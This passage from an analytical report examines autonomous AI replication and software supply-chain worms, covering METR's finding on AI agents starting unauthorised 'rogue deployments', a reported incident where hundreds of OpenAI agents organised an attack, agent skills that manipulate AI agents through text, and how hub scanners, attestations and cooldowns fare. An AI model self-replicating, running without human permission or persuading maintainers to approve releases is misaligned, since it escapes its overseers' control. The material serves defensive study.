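*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing METR, put the skill needed for autonomous replication at the level of software tasks that take weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Copying alone took much less time than weeks in Air and colleagues' tests, where agents could make a working copy on a weak server in under an hour. But the agents did not have to pay for the server, find it themselves or stay hidden on it, so the longer estimate may still be reasonable for the whole cycle.

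In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. The companies could remove non-public details from the report, so outsiders can't check all the evidence.

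The July incident at OpenAI fits both halves of METR's conclusion, because hundreds of agents organised the attack but many of them stopped at the same moment. Unlike a population outside the company, the agents never had to find or pay for hardware.

Two of the companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases. These changes came while the measured ability to self-replicate was rising, so they are poor evidence that the threat has shrunk.

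The fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* has about 100,000 rogue agents running by November 2026 and a million by early 2027. Nothing in the public record resembles this. The scenario includes resource limits, and the discussion attached to it puts the maximum population at a few million because the imagined model is so large.

### Rivalries between malware authors

In early 2004, three families of email worms, Bagle, Netsky and Mydoom, competed for the same Windows computers. The Register (2004) counted nine new versions of Bagle and three of Netsky in less than a week. Netsky removed most of the rival worms it found, according to ESJ's *worm writers oneup each other* (2004), and Mydoom's authors responded with a version that Netsky did not yet disable.

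Accounts differ on what the worm writers were fighting over. The security firm Central Command, cited by Network Computing, thought they wanted control of the huge number of computers that the worms had left open to later commands. ESJ suggested that Netsky's writers didn't want to share the information the worms harvested. Chris Belthoff of the security company Sophos told the NZ Herald that spammers were probably behind Mydoom and Bagle, but that Netsky's writer had no profit motive and might just be jealous of the attention. If so, Netsky's writer was removing rival worms without needing what their writers were after.

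There is no sign that the rivalry reduced total infection. According to *Beagle Lessons 1* (Beagle is another name for Bagle), the three worms caused more virus activity in two months than all malicious code had in an earlier period. Deleting a rival doesn't clean a computer if the new worm stays on it. The feud may have made things worse by encouraging new versions. Four of these, all versions of Bagle, had infected many computers.

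ITPro's *Criminal gangs engage in turf war over botnets* reports that the arrest of Netsky's 18-year-old author, Sven Jaschan, ended the conflict. But his worms remained among the most widespread in email traffic.

A similar case appeared on cloud systems in 2026. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes malware that spreads between exposed cloud services, steals credentials and removes the tools of TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy attack. SecurityWeek's *‘PCPJack’ Worm Removes TeamPCP Infections, Steals Credentials* reports that the malware has been active since late April. Cloud machines are fairly clearly worth competing for, because one machine may hold credentials that give access to many others.

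A SentinelOne researcher says in Infosecurity Magazine's *PCPJack Campaign Boots TeamPCP Off Compromised Machines* that many of PCPJack's targets resemble those of TeamPCP's early campaigns in December 2025. A former TeamPCP associate might be behind PCPJack, but two unconnected groups could also pick the same weak services. As in 2004, a machine is still compromised when one group's malware replaces another's.

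### Would competition reduce the total?

The reinfection model shows that competition could raise or lower total infection. Suppose worm A has a reproduction number of 3, so on its own it reaches a steady level of two-thirds of all machines. Worm B has a reproduction number of 1.5, and a machine can hold only one worm. If neither can remove the other, B dies out and the total stays at two-thirds, because A leaves only a third of the machines free and each B infection therefore causes only 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5 more.

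Now suppose B can evict A. B then settles on a third of the machines and A falls to a sixth, so the total infected drops to half. If B also had a reproduction number of 6, it would eliminate A and the total would rise to five-sixths. A slow worm that removes a fast one may therefore reduce the total, while a faster one increases it, so defenders can't assume that competition between worms will reduce infections.

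Nobody has observed competition between autonomous agent populations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies that evade detection better, make money more efficiently or resist interference will replace less capable ones. This is an inference, and it holds only if the copies need the same scarce resource.

Some resources would cause more conflict than others. Two agents that each need a whole GPU can't use the same one at full speed. They can share a stolen publishing credential for a while, but careless use by one may get it cancelled for both. A population that runs on stolen keys and one that runs on hijacked GPUs might hardly affect each other. Agents may also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did after training that rewarded working together.

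### Is anything on the hubs evolving?

Evolution by natural selection requires that copies differ, that later copies inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many descendants survive. Malware can change over time without meeting these conditions, because a person may be rewriting it.

Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure said in iTnews' *Bagle, Netsky and MyDoom feud at your expense* that Bagle's writer, for example, apparently watched how quickly antivirus companies detected each version and then altered the next one. By 12 July 2004 there were 27 versions, and *Beagle Lessons 2* found little new in the 27th beyond its compression and some changed names. Detection eliminated some versions and the writer learned from that, which is somewhat like selective breeding and likewise depends on a person to direct it.

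The Shai-Hulud worms could have moved beyond that stage when their source code became public in May 2026. Akamai couldn't be certain that the released code matched the code used in the TanStack wave, but it was complete and working. It included advice for future operators, so whoever released it seems to have expected others to use it. Many people could now make their own versions, and any version could pass on its changes when it copied itself.

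The later record shows plenty of inheritance but little evidence of selection. The file that reappeared in September hadn't changed since May, and people had planned the ChainDrop wave well in advance. Some human-made versions may well spread better than others, but to show selection, researchers would have to trace which version each infection came from and compare how many further infections each version caused.

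Copied agent skills are a weaker candidate. The republished skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found vary in name, and a skill may last longer if its name attracts more users or helps it avoid removal. But a surviving skill doesn't publish another one. If a hub removed nine-tenths of the skills with malicious code and only a tenth of those with malicious instructions, skills with malicious instructions would soon make up most of the malicious skills left. The skills added the next month would still depend on what people chose to upload.

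Families of AI models on Hugging Face look much more like biological populations. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models and traced which ones developers had made by adapting others. Some lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long, and the number of offspring varies widely. In their data, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own. The ten largest families grew slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as one would expect if interest in a model eventually runs out.

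Traits also change between parent and child models. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child links, mostly from restrictive or commercial licences towards more open ones. Models also tended to support fewer languages than their parents and to have shorter documentation. Two models adapted from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. This could happen if developers tend to make the same changes, but not if the changes were random.

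Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as a preference among developers for openness. That is plausible, but such trends can occur without selection. For example, 100 models with licence A and 100 with licence B might each have exactly one child. If 15 children of A models switch to B and no children of B models switch to A, the next generation has 85 models with A and 115 with B. Licence B is now more common, even though neither licence helped a model have more children. To demonstrate selection, the researchers would need to compare how many descendants models with different traits leave.

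Their measurements also come from descriptions that developers attach to models, not from the weights, and they leave competition between families to future work. In any case, the models do not reproduce by themselves. People choose which model to adapt, make the changes and upload the result.

Laboratory experiments come closer to selection without human direction. In the AgentWorm tests, agents reworded the instructions they passed on in direct messages, and the vaguer versions spread less well. These changes were inherited and affected the number of descendants, but each chain followed a single line and no versions competed. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own program after a failure. If its copies inherited a useful change that made them spread faster, selection could begin without human direction, but the worm's longest line of descent was only seven generations.

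## How much does scanning uploads catch?

Hubs can't rely on scarcity or rivalry to limit malware, so most also scan uploads. Scanners catch a lot of malware that resembles earlier attacks, but they are worse at catching new kinds. They also flag some harmless uploads. Because nearly all uploads are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate makes it risky to block flagged uploads automatically.

### How a scanner judges an upload

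The oldest method compares an upload with signatures of known malware. Some signatures are hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes at all. Others are fragments that many versions of the same malware share. Checking hashes is fast and almost never flags a harmless file, but it finds only exact copies. VirusTotal, a Google service, combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines that rely mainly on signatures and reputation.

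Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for risky operations, such as reading stored passwords or downloading and starting another program. It can find malware nobody has seen before, but it also flags legitimate software, because many installers download and start other programs.

A sandbox runs the upload on an isolated computer and records what it does. This gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow and misses harmful behaviour that doesn't occur during the test. To build MalSkillBench, a benchmark of malicious skills, Guo and colleagues tested generated skills in a sandbox for up to six minutes each. Attacks written as code worked in 94.5% of cases, compared with 75.8% for attacks written as instructions to the agent. The instruction attacks left no trace in the computer's activity records, so a language model had to judge from the agent's replies whether they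 had worked.

Language models can also review an upload by reading a skill's instructions and code together and judging whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose. Different models often reach different answers.

### What the hubs run now

Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file each time someone changes a repository. If it finds an unsafe file, it warns users and advises the owner to remove the file, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It also runs picklescan, which checks pickle files for dangerous code, and displays results from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI. JFrog's scanner is designed to reduce false alarms, since code inside model weights is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* notes that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's product doesn't,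 and vice versa.

npm was already scanning every package version by April 2026, with a person confirming each detection before npm acted. In July it announced that it would scan new versions before anyone could install them. The scan typically takes about five minutes, and npm then publishes the version, holds it for manual review or blocks it, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). Publishers may be able to appeal against a block.

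PyPI's quarantine process starts with reports, many of which arrive after a package is public. *GitHub Expands Supply Chain Malware Detection From npm to 8 Package Registries* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that GitHub's Dependabot now warns projects about known malicious dependencies from eight registries, including PyPI. These warnings help people who have installed such a package, but don't stop it from being uploaded.

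ClawHub has the most layers of scanning. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risks in a skill's instructions and permissions. An OpenAI language model then uses these results and information about the skill's origin to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

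Koc and colleagues write that these checks run before a skill enters the public catalogue, but OpenClaw's documentation describes checks on published releases. Koc and colleagues' data on public skills include 206 with a malicious verdict, so either some of these skills got past the first check or some verdicts changed later.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a hub receives 10,000 uploads, 10 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 90% of malicious uploads but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The scanner would flag 9 malicious uploads and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alerts would be correct.

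If each alert takes a reviewer 15 minutes, the hub's reviewers work about 27 hours to find nine malicious uploads. If the hub instead blocks everything the scanner flags, it blocks eleven honest uploads for every malicious one.

A better catch rate would hardly help, because a scanner that found all ten malicious uploads would still raise 100 false alarms. Wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless uploads would cut the false alarms to about ten, and almost half the alerts would then be real.

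The result also depends on how common malware is. GitHub reports that people publish over 30,000 npm packages a day and that hundreds of new ones contain malicious code. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* cites a much lower figure from the security company Sonatype for earlier in 2026, around 46 a day. The table applies the same imaginary scanner to both rates and to the rate Koi found on ClawHub during ClawHavoc.

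| Uploads scanned | Malicious | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in the example | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 30,000 on npm, with Sonatype's figure | 46 | 41 | 300 | 12% |
| 30,000 on npm, if "hundreds" means 300 | 300 | 270 | 297 | 48% |
| 2,857 on ClawHub, early February 2026 | 341 | 307 | 25 | 92% |

Alerts from the same scanner are therefore more likely to be correct during a large campaign than on a quiet day.

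GitHub said in April that people reviewed npm's detections because a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware argues that manual review is incompatible with a decision in about five minutes, so npm must have automated its blocking. That doesn't quite follow, because npm can still hold doubtful packages for manual review and could be automatically blocking only clear matches.

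OpenSourceMalware has a stronger case when it criticises the lack of figures. npm's announcement gives no catch rate, false-alarm rate or time limit for appeals. It does show that npm expects false alarms, because maintainers of legitimate security tools that resemble malware must now declare this and explain the tool's purpose. They can't withdraw the declaration in later versions. OpenSourceMalware points out that attackers are unlikely to make such a declaration.

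### How well do skill scanners work?

MalSkillBench is a fairly broad test of skill scanners. Guo and colleagues ran the scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. The last column applies each scanner's false-alarm rate to the earlier example of 10,000 uploads.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | False alarms in 10,000 uploads |
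|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | about 2,340 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | about 3,660 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | about 1,550 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | about 205 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | about 10 |

None of these scanners would work well as an automatic block across a whole hub. Sentry's scanner would catch almost all the malicious uploads in the example, but it would also block nearly a quarter of the honest ones. VirusTotal would rarely block an honest upload, but it would catch only about two of the ten malicious ones.

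A high catch rate doesn't show that a scanner works unless the false-alarm rate is also known. Attention Tracker, a tool built to detect manipulative prompts, caught all the malicious skills because it flagged every skill in the test, including all 4,000 harmless ones.

VirusTotal's false-alarm rate is probably lower here than it would be elsewhere. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal and so may have removed any that VirusTotal wrongly flags.

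VirusTotal's catch rate depends heavily on the type of malicious skill. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills to cover many kinds of attack, and another 703 came from real campaigns. VirusTotal did better on the real skills, catching 87.9% of them. Most of the real skills delivered conventional malware, and it caught 99.3% of those, but it caught only 9.1% of the 33 that directly stole credentials. AI-Infra-Guard did worse on the real skills than on the generated ones, catching 74.0%.

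If attackers keep repeating ClawHavoc, the higher VirusTotal figure is the better estimate of how much scanning will catch. It may still be too high for the first day of a campaign, because antivirus companies may have added signatures after the skills were first reported.

Most scanners were worse at catching attacks written as instructions than attacks written as code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the code attacks but 74.8% of the instruction attacks, and Cisco's scanner fell from 96.5% to 83.1%. The paper's detailed results show that the strongest scanner, Sentry's, still caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks, although the abstract describes a similar collapse for it.

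### Three scanners, few shared alerts

Koc and colleagues compared ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 public skills, as they stood on 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, more than half. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

The scanners appear to disagree almost completely, partly because some flag far more skills than others. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal only 5,225, so even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal did, the two would have shared only 16% of their combined alerts. They actually shared 9.4%. SkillSpector also flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of skills overall, so those two agree more than they first appear to.

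The scanners also check for different things. SkillSpector flags what a skill could do if something went wrong, so an alert doesn't mean the skill is malicious. One skill that copies meeting notes received the maximum risk score because it uses the owner's stored login, but it does so openly, and ClawHub's final verdict was clean. Of the skills ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector only 7%. None of the three scanners flagged about a quarter of them, and ClawHub based those verdicts on other information, such as the skill's origin.

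The final verdicts in Koc and colleagues' study came from a language model rather than people, so the study did not measure accuracy. The researchers work at the OpenClaw Foundation, which supports ClawHub's software, and at NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They recommend combining several kinds of scanner and having people judge disputed cases.

The final verdict was "suspicious" for 25,504 skills. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take one reviewer more than three years of full-time work.

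### Why 99.65% precision doesn't carry over

The scanner that Bae and Yagemann built for the Go campaign had a precision of 99.65%, meaning that share of its alerts was correct. Its few false alarms came from legitimate installers that fetched and ran trusted software in the same way as the malware.

The researchers based the scanner's rules on examples from this campaign and did not intend it to find other Go malware. Precision also does not count the malware a scanner misses. If the data had included another thousand malicious modules from an unrelated campaign and the scanner had missed them all, its precision would still have been 99.65%.

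The figure also depends on where the researchers looked. They had already narrowed the index to likely suspects, and almost 4% of these were malicious. The scanner wrongly flagged about 0.014% of the rest. If 10,000 uploads included ten modules from this campaign, the same false-alarm rate would produce one or two false alarms, and precision would fall to about 88%. That is still excellent, but it applies only to a campaign that researchers already understand.

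### What got through

In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found at least two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but had passed the scanner Picklescan. Picklescan checked files against a list of dangerous functions. It also processed files differently from the software that loads models, so it could miss code that would still run.

ReversingLabs' Karlo Zanki thought the models looked more like a test of a method than an active attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. After ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, Hugging Face quickly removed them, and picklescan got better at checking damaged files. Zanki objected more broadly that a list of known dangers can't keep up with new ones. The scanner in Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* goes further by examining the paths a file's code might take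 when it runs.

npm's failure in September 2026 is harder to excuse, because security companies had published the hash of the returning Shai-Hulud file in May. Woollacott quotes Aikido's Charlie Eriksen, who pointed out that finding it required only a lookup. npm had even blocked uploads with known traces of the first Shai-Hulud worm a year earlier.

The new system may have lacked the signature, or it may have raised an alert that nobody acted on. npm had not responded to ITPro's questions when Woollacott's article appeared. ChainDrop is less clear evidence against the new scanning. It struck a week after the announcement, which gave no start date, so the scanning may not have begun by then.

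Small campaigns can escape notice for much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes one that had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023, so few that they would be hard to notice among 30,000 packages a day.

Skills can also do harm through plain-language instructions, in which case there may be no malicious code to find. Hossain and colleagues tested scanners on 78 skills they considered malicious and 22 harmless ones. Of 19 skills that were dangerous because they manipulated the agent through text, ClawHub's scanner flagged three and VirusTotal flagged none. The researchers' own tool flagged all 78 and none of the harmless skills.

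There are reasons to doubt that perfect score. Some of the problems they describe, such as failing to check a user's input, could be carelessness rather than malice. Their sandbox confirmed harmful behaviour in only six of the 78. They tested a skill there only if VirusTotal or ClawHub's scanner had also flagged it, so the sandbox could not confirm harm in any skill that both had missed.

The results also varied with the language model. When the researchers tried four models on the same collection, one flagged vulnerabilities in 35% of the skills and another in 95%. If these were the same 100 skills, the second model must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones. The basic finding that code scanners miss harmful instructions is still plausible, and it fits Guo and colleagues' larger test.

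Even a correct warning may have no effect. VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner had both marked one of the skills as suspicious, but the agent in the test used it anyway and tried to install an unrelated program. The attempt failed only because the agent lacked administrator rights.

### Before release or after

Scanning uploads before release can prevent every infection from the ones it catches, while scanning them afterwards only shortens the time they stay online. How much this difference matters depends on how fast the worm spreads.

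In the earlier example, each infected version of the worm causes 0.125 new infections an hour and stays up for 24 hours, so the reproduction number R is 3. If a scan before release catches 90% of the worm's copies, R falls to 0.3. If a scan after release catches the same share but takes an hour to remove them, R is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 3, or about 0.41, so the outbreak still dies out. A worm that spreads ten times as fast and stays up a tenth as long also has an R of 3, but the later scan only reduces it to 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 3, or about 1.43. That outbreak keeps growing, whereas the scan before release would still reduce R to 0.3.

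This assumes the scanner catches nine in ten copies of the same worm. Copies of a fixed-code worm are nearly identical, so a scanner will probably recognise almost all of them or almost none. A 90% catch rate across different worms would then mean that nine worms in ten fail to spread, while the tenth spreads at full speed until someone updates the scanner.

Scanning after release is still useful because a file that looked harmless when it was uploaded may match a signature written later. JFrog rescans public models every few hours. A later scan can also catch a version whose harmful part was not in the original upload, provided the scan checks what the software fetches.

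Agents that write their own code would weaken signature scanning. Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm wrote a new attack for each machine, so a signature for one attack might not match the next. The worm's copies might still share enough of their underlying program for a scanner to recognise them. Upload scanners would not detect an agent that spread directly between machines without publishing anything.

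## Can provenance, publishing rules and delays stop the spread?

Scanners check an upload's contents. Hubs can also check where a release came from or make stolen credentials harder to use, and users can wait before installing new releases. npm has added rules of all three kinds since the first Shai-Hulud worm.

### What a signature establishes

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a build service made an artifact. npm introduced attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Making and checking one takes four steps:

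1. A build service such as GitHub Actions runs the project's release process and gives it a short-lived digital identity, which includes the name of the repository.
2. Sigstore, a public signing service, checks this identity and issues a certificate for it. The certificate soon expires, so the project has no permanent signing key for a thief to copy.
3. The release process signs a record that links the identity to the package's hash, and the registry publishes the record.
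4. A user's software checks that the signature is valid, that the hash matches the downloaded file and that the repository is the expected one.

If these checks succeed, the file came from that repository's release process and nobody has changed it since. The user still doesn't know whether the code is safe, whether a maintainer approved it or whether someone interfered with the build.

With trusted publishing, the same short-lived identity also serves as the publishing credential. The maintainer registers a release process with the registry, which then accepts new versions from that process without a stored token. PyPI has offered this since 2023, and npm has offered it since July 2025 (GitHub, 2025). npm also attaches an attestation automatically, unless the source repository is private.

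Switching to trusted publishing takes some work. One developer needed steps that npm's documentation didn't make clear (philna.sh, 2026). A package must also exist before its owner can turn on trusted publishing, so the first version still has to be published by hand (Bahmutov, 2026, *How To Publish To NPM From GitHub Actions*).

A package that adopts trusted publishing may still accept uploads made the older way, with a maintainer's account or token. The popular npm package axios had used trusted publishing, but in March 2026 an attacker released two malicious versions through the lead maintainer's own account. Santos-Grueiro reports that crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, has a setting that refuses uploads made with ordinary tokens.

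Publishers can sign models too. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a model-signing tool in 2025, and Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes to a repository. Users who check a signature can detect a swapped file or an impostor. But a model's signature helps them judge safety less than a package's attestation does, because they can read a package's source code and rebuild it, while nobody can read billions of weights and few users could afford to repeat the training.

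### How many releases carry an attestation

Most packages have no provenance attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found attestations on the latest versions of 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems. Depending on the registry, 14.7% to 42.4% of packages lacked a valid link to their source code.

Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, counting only packages with regular releases. These results are compatible with the much lower figures because registries hold many packages that their owners rarely update. Neither study includes a count of signed models.

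Attestations also do nothing unless someone checks them. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has an optional rule that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than an earlier release's. Weaker evidence may mean that an attacker has bypassed the project's usual release process. Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and it flagged 17. The attackers already had enough access to satisfy the rule in 15 of those 17 cases.

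The rule missed the other 24 because their packages had no earlier evidence to compare. In a wider census of npm malware, only 17.5% of attacked packages had any. (That share is uncertain, with a range of 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns dominate the data.)

The rule can also block a security fix. With it turned on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the thousand most popular npm packages. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of these failures. It fixed a vulnerability in an older line of the package. A maintainer had published it by hand, and the rule cannot distinguish that from a release published by a thief. In response, 994 public repositories now make an exception for that release.

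### The TanStack compromise

The May 2026 attack on TanStack, which makes widely used components for web applications, is a harder test because the malicious versions went out through the project's real release process.

On the morning of 11 May, an outsider proposed a change to one of its repositories. An automated check ran code from the proposal before any maintainer had approved it. The code left contaminated files in storage that the release process also used. The outsider then withdrew the proposal, but the files stayed.

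Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release process. The process loaded the contaminated files, and the malicious code in them published to npm using the process's short-lived identity rather than a stolen npm token. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official security advisory, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC.

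The attestations on these versions were valid and listed the correct repository and release process, so a user who checked every detail in them would have found nothing wrong.

An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. TanStack's *Postmortem* says the project had no alert of its own. TanStack could not delete most of the malicious versions because npm doesn't let owners remove a package that other packages depend on. It had to wait for npm's security team to remove them, and it says this added hours during which people could still install the malware.

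The attack was also easier to notice because the malicious code broke the project's tests, which TanStack attributes to luck. Both release runs therefore failed, but packages were still published during them. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, argues that an alert on this mismatch could have detected the attack within minutes.

Several reports described the packages as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project replies that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which shows which source repository and build service a package came from. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build cannot contaminate another's files or reach the signing secrets. The project says this isolation would have prevented the attack. That seems right for the route the attacker used, but isolation can't help if the source code or release instructions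 are malicious.

One victim, the software company Grafana Labs, later confirmed in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the attackers had got into its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

GitHub has since restricted this route. According to its list of changes, in June it stopped less trusted jobs from altering stored files they share with release processes, and it made the automated handling of outsiders' code safer by default. It also announced plans to block the riskiest type of automated job by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026.

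The Red Hat incident of 1 June, three weeks after TanStack, exposed the same weakness in attestations. The attacker used a maintainer's GitHub account to run a counterfeit release process outside the project's protected main branch. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages still had valid provenance and that npm's trusted publishing accepted them. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. Up to 84 of these versions could be TanStack's.

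### Tensorlake and the flaw in repository names

On 8 October 2026, a malicious version of Tensorlake's official npm package was available for a few hours. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that it carried a Shai-Hulud worm that searched for credentials for AI tools and cloud services. The worm could republish a victim's other packages with valid attestations. Like some earlier versions, it could also delete the victim's files. This version would do so if someone revoked the stolen GitHub tokens.

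This account needs some caution because it dates Shai-Hulud's first appearance to August 2026, eleven months too late, and omits the repository named in the attestations. If that was the victim's own repository, careful users would have had no warning, as at TanStack. Otherwise, users could have detected the worm by checking the repository, but not by checking only for a valid signature.

The other October case was a flaw in trusted publishing itself. npm recognised a trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent ID number. GitHub names can pass to new owners, so the new owner of an old name could have gained the right to publish someone else's package. The security company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, according to *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026). GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after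 Bloom reported it.

Bloom's count measures how many packages were exposed, not how many were taken over. The exposed packages had a little over 10 million downloads in total, or about 7,000 each, so most were probably obscure. Still, GitHub already knew about this kind of problem. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that it would therefore add permanent IDs to the identities its build service presents to cloud providers.

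### Rules that act on spread

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes in 2026 altered defaults instead of adding options. New defaults apply even to projects that never change a setting, and a worm needs only those projects to spread. The table includes pnpm and Dependabot, which are tools for hub users.

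| Rule | Who has adopted it | Cost | Main effect on spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each release with a second login step | npm: optional from May 2026, default for trusted publishers from September | Someone must be present for every release | Fewer infections per case |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | PyPI, 2023; npm, July 2025 | Set-up work, and only some build services qualify | Fewer infections per case |
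| No setup scripts by default | pnpm, January 2025; npm, July 2026 | Users must approve the scripts that some packages need | Fewer reachable victims |
| Hold on an account after a suspicious change | npm, June 2026, for high-impact accounts | 72 hours without publishing | Fewer outbreaks start |
| Minimum account age | ClawHub, one week | A short wait for newcomers | Seeded campaigns start later |
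| Limit on releases per hour | Not in GitHub's list of 2026 changes | Delays for projects that release many packages together | Fewer infections per case |
| Cooldown | npm, optional, February 2026; pnpm, one day, April 2026; Dependabot, three days, July 2026 | Ordinary fixes arrive later | Fewer reachable victims |

None of these rules shortens the time a malicious version stays online, which depends on scanning, reports and takedowns.

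Requiring approval for each release is the most direct control on a worm. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue where each new version, even one from a trusted publisher, waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. A worm that steals only an automated credential can add versions to the queue but can't approve them. TanStack complained that trusted publishing had no review of individual releases, and staged publishing became generally available eleven days after the attack.

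Since September, trusted publishers can only submit versions to this queue by default, and maintainers can't approve a version until npm has scanned it. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that a package can also have several trusted publishers. Previously, a package could have only one, and some maintainers kept a long-lived token for their other releases.

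How much approval lowers the reproduction number, R, depends on how many projects use it. In the earlier example with an R of 3, approval would have to stop more than two-thirds of new infections to bring R below one. A maintainer who approves every release out of habit adds little protection, although 84 unexpected versions at once would be hard to miss. An agent might also try to persuade the maintainer, as the one in AISI's exercise did without success.

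Staging can cause installations to fail for users who turn on pnpm's evidence rule. Recent versions of pnpm rank a staged release above an ordinary one, so once a package has had a staged release, its later releases must be staged too. Santos-Grueiro traced five new installation failures to this.

Short-lived credentials leave a worm less to steal. npm limits publishing tokens to 90 days for maintainers who still use stored tokens, according to CircleCI, a build service that joined npm's trusted publishing in April 2026. That is far too long to affect an outbreak that lasts hours, but it does limit how long a thief can keep a token in reserve. A 90-day token stolen in the wave of 19 May would have expired before the same worm file reappeared 111 days later.

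npm's 72-hour hold guards against stolen accounts. A high-impact account becomes read-only for that time if someone changes its email address or logs in with a recovery code. The axios attacker had changed the account's email address, so this rule, had it existed in March, would probably have given the maintainer time to react. ClawHub's age rule is weaker, because a worm that publishes from a stolen account gets past it immediately.

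Turning off setup scripts should have a large effect for a while. Robert found from npm's release records that pnpm did this eighteen months before npm. The TanStack and Tensorlake malware ran during installation, which npm 12's defaults would have prevented. The effect will fade if more worms wait to run until developers use the package, as the one in MemOS did.

Limiting how many packages an account can update per hour would slow bursts of malicious releases. Under a hypothetical limit of ten, the burst of 323 packages on npm on 19 May would have taken more than 32 hours instead of about one. Hijacked releases typically stay up for about three hours, which would be enough time to update roughly 30 packages at that rate. But TanStack also releases dozens of related packages together for legitimate reasons. The limit would disrupt such projects less if npm asked for a person's approval only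 above it.

### How many attacks a cooldown would have avoided

A cooldown works because most malicious releases are taken down quickly. If a company's software refuses any version less than a day old, a version that npm removes after three hours never reaches the company.

William Woodruff, a software security engineer, made this case in November 2025 (Willison, 2025). Nesbitt (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. Santos-Grueiro tried different defences on the same 41 malicious releases, which allows a finer comparison.

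| Defence | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 |
|---|---|
| pnpm's evidence rule | 17 |
| One-day cooldown | 36 |
| Seven-day cooldown | 40 |
| One-day cooldown with the evidence rule | 41 |

The longest known survival of a malicious release was 2.5 days, so Dependabot's default three-day cooldown would have worked as well as a seven-day one. A one-day cooldown would have kept out every malicious release in 10 of the 12 attacks.

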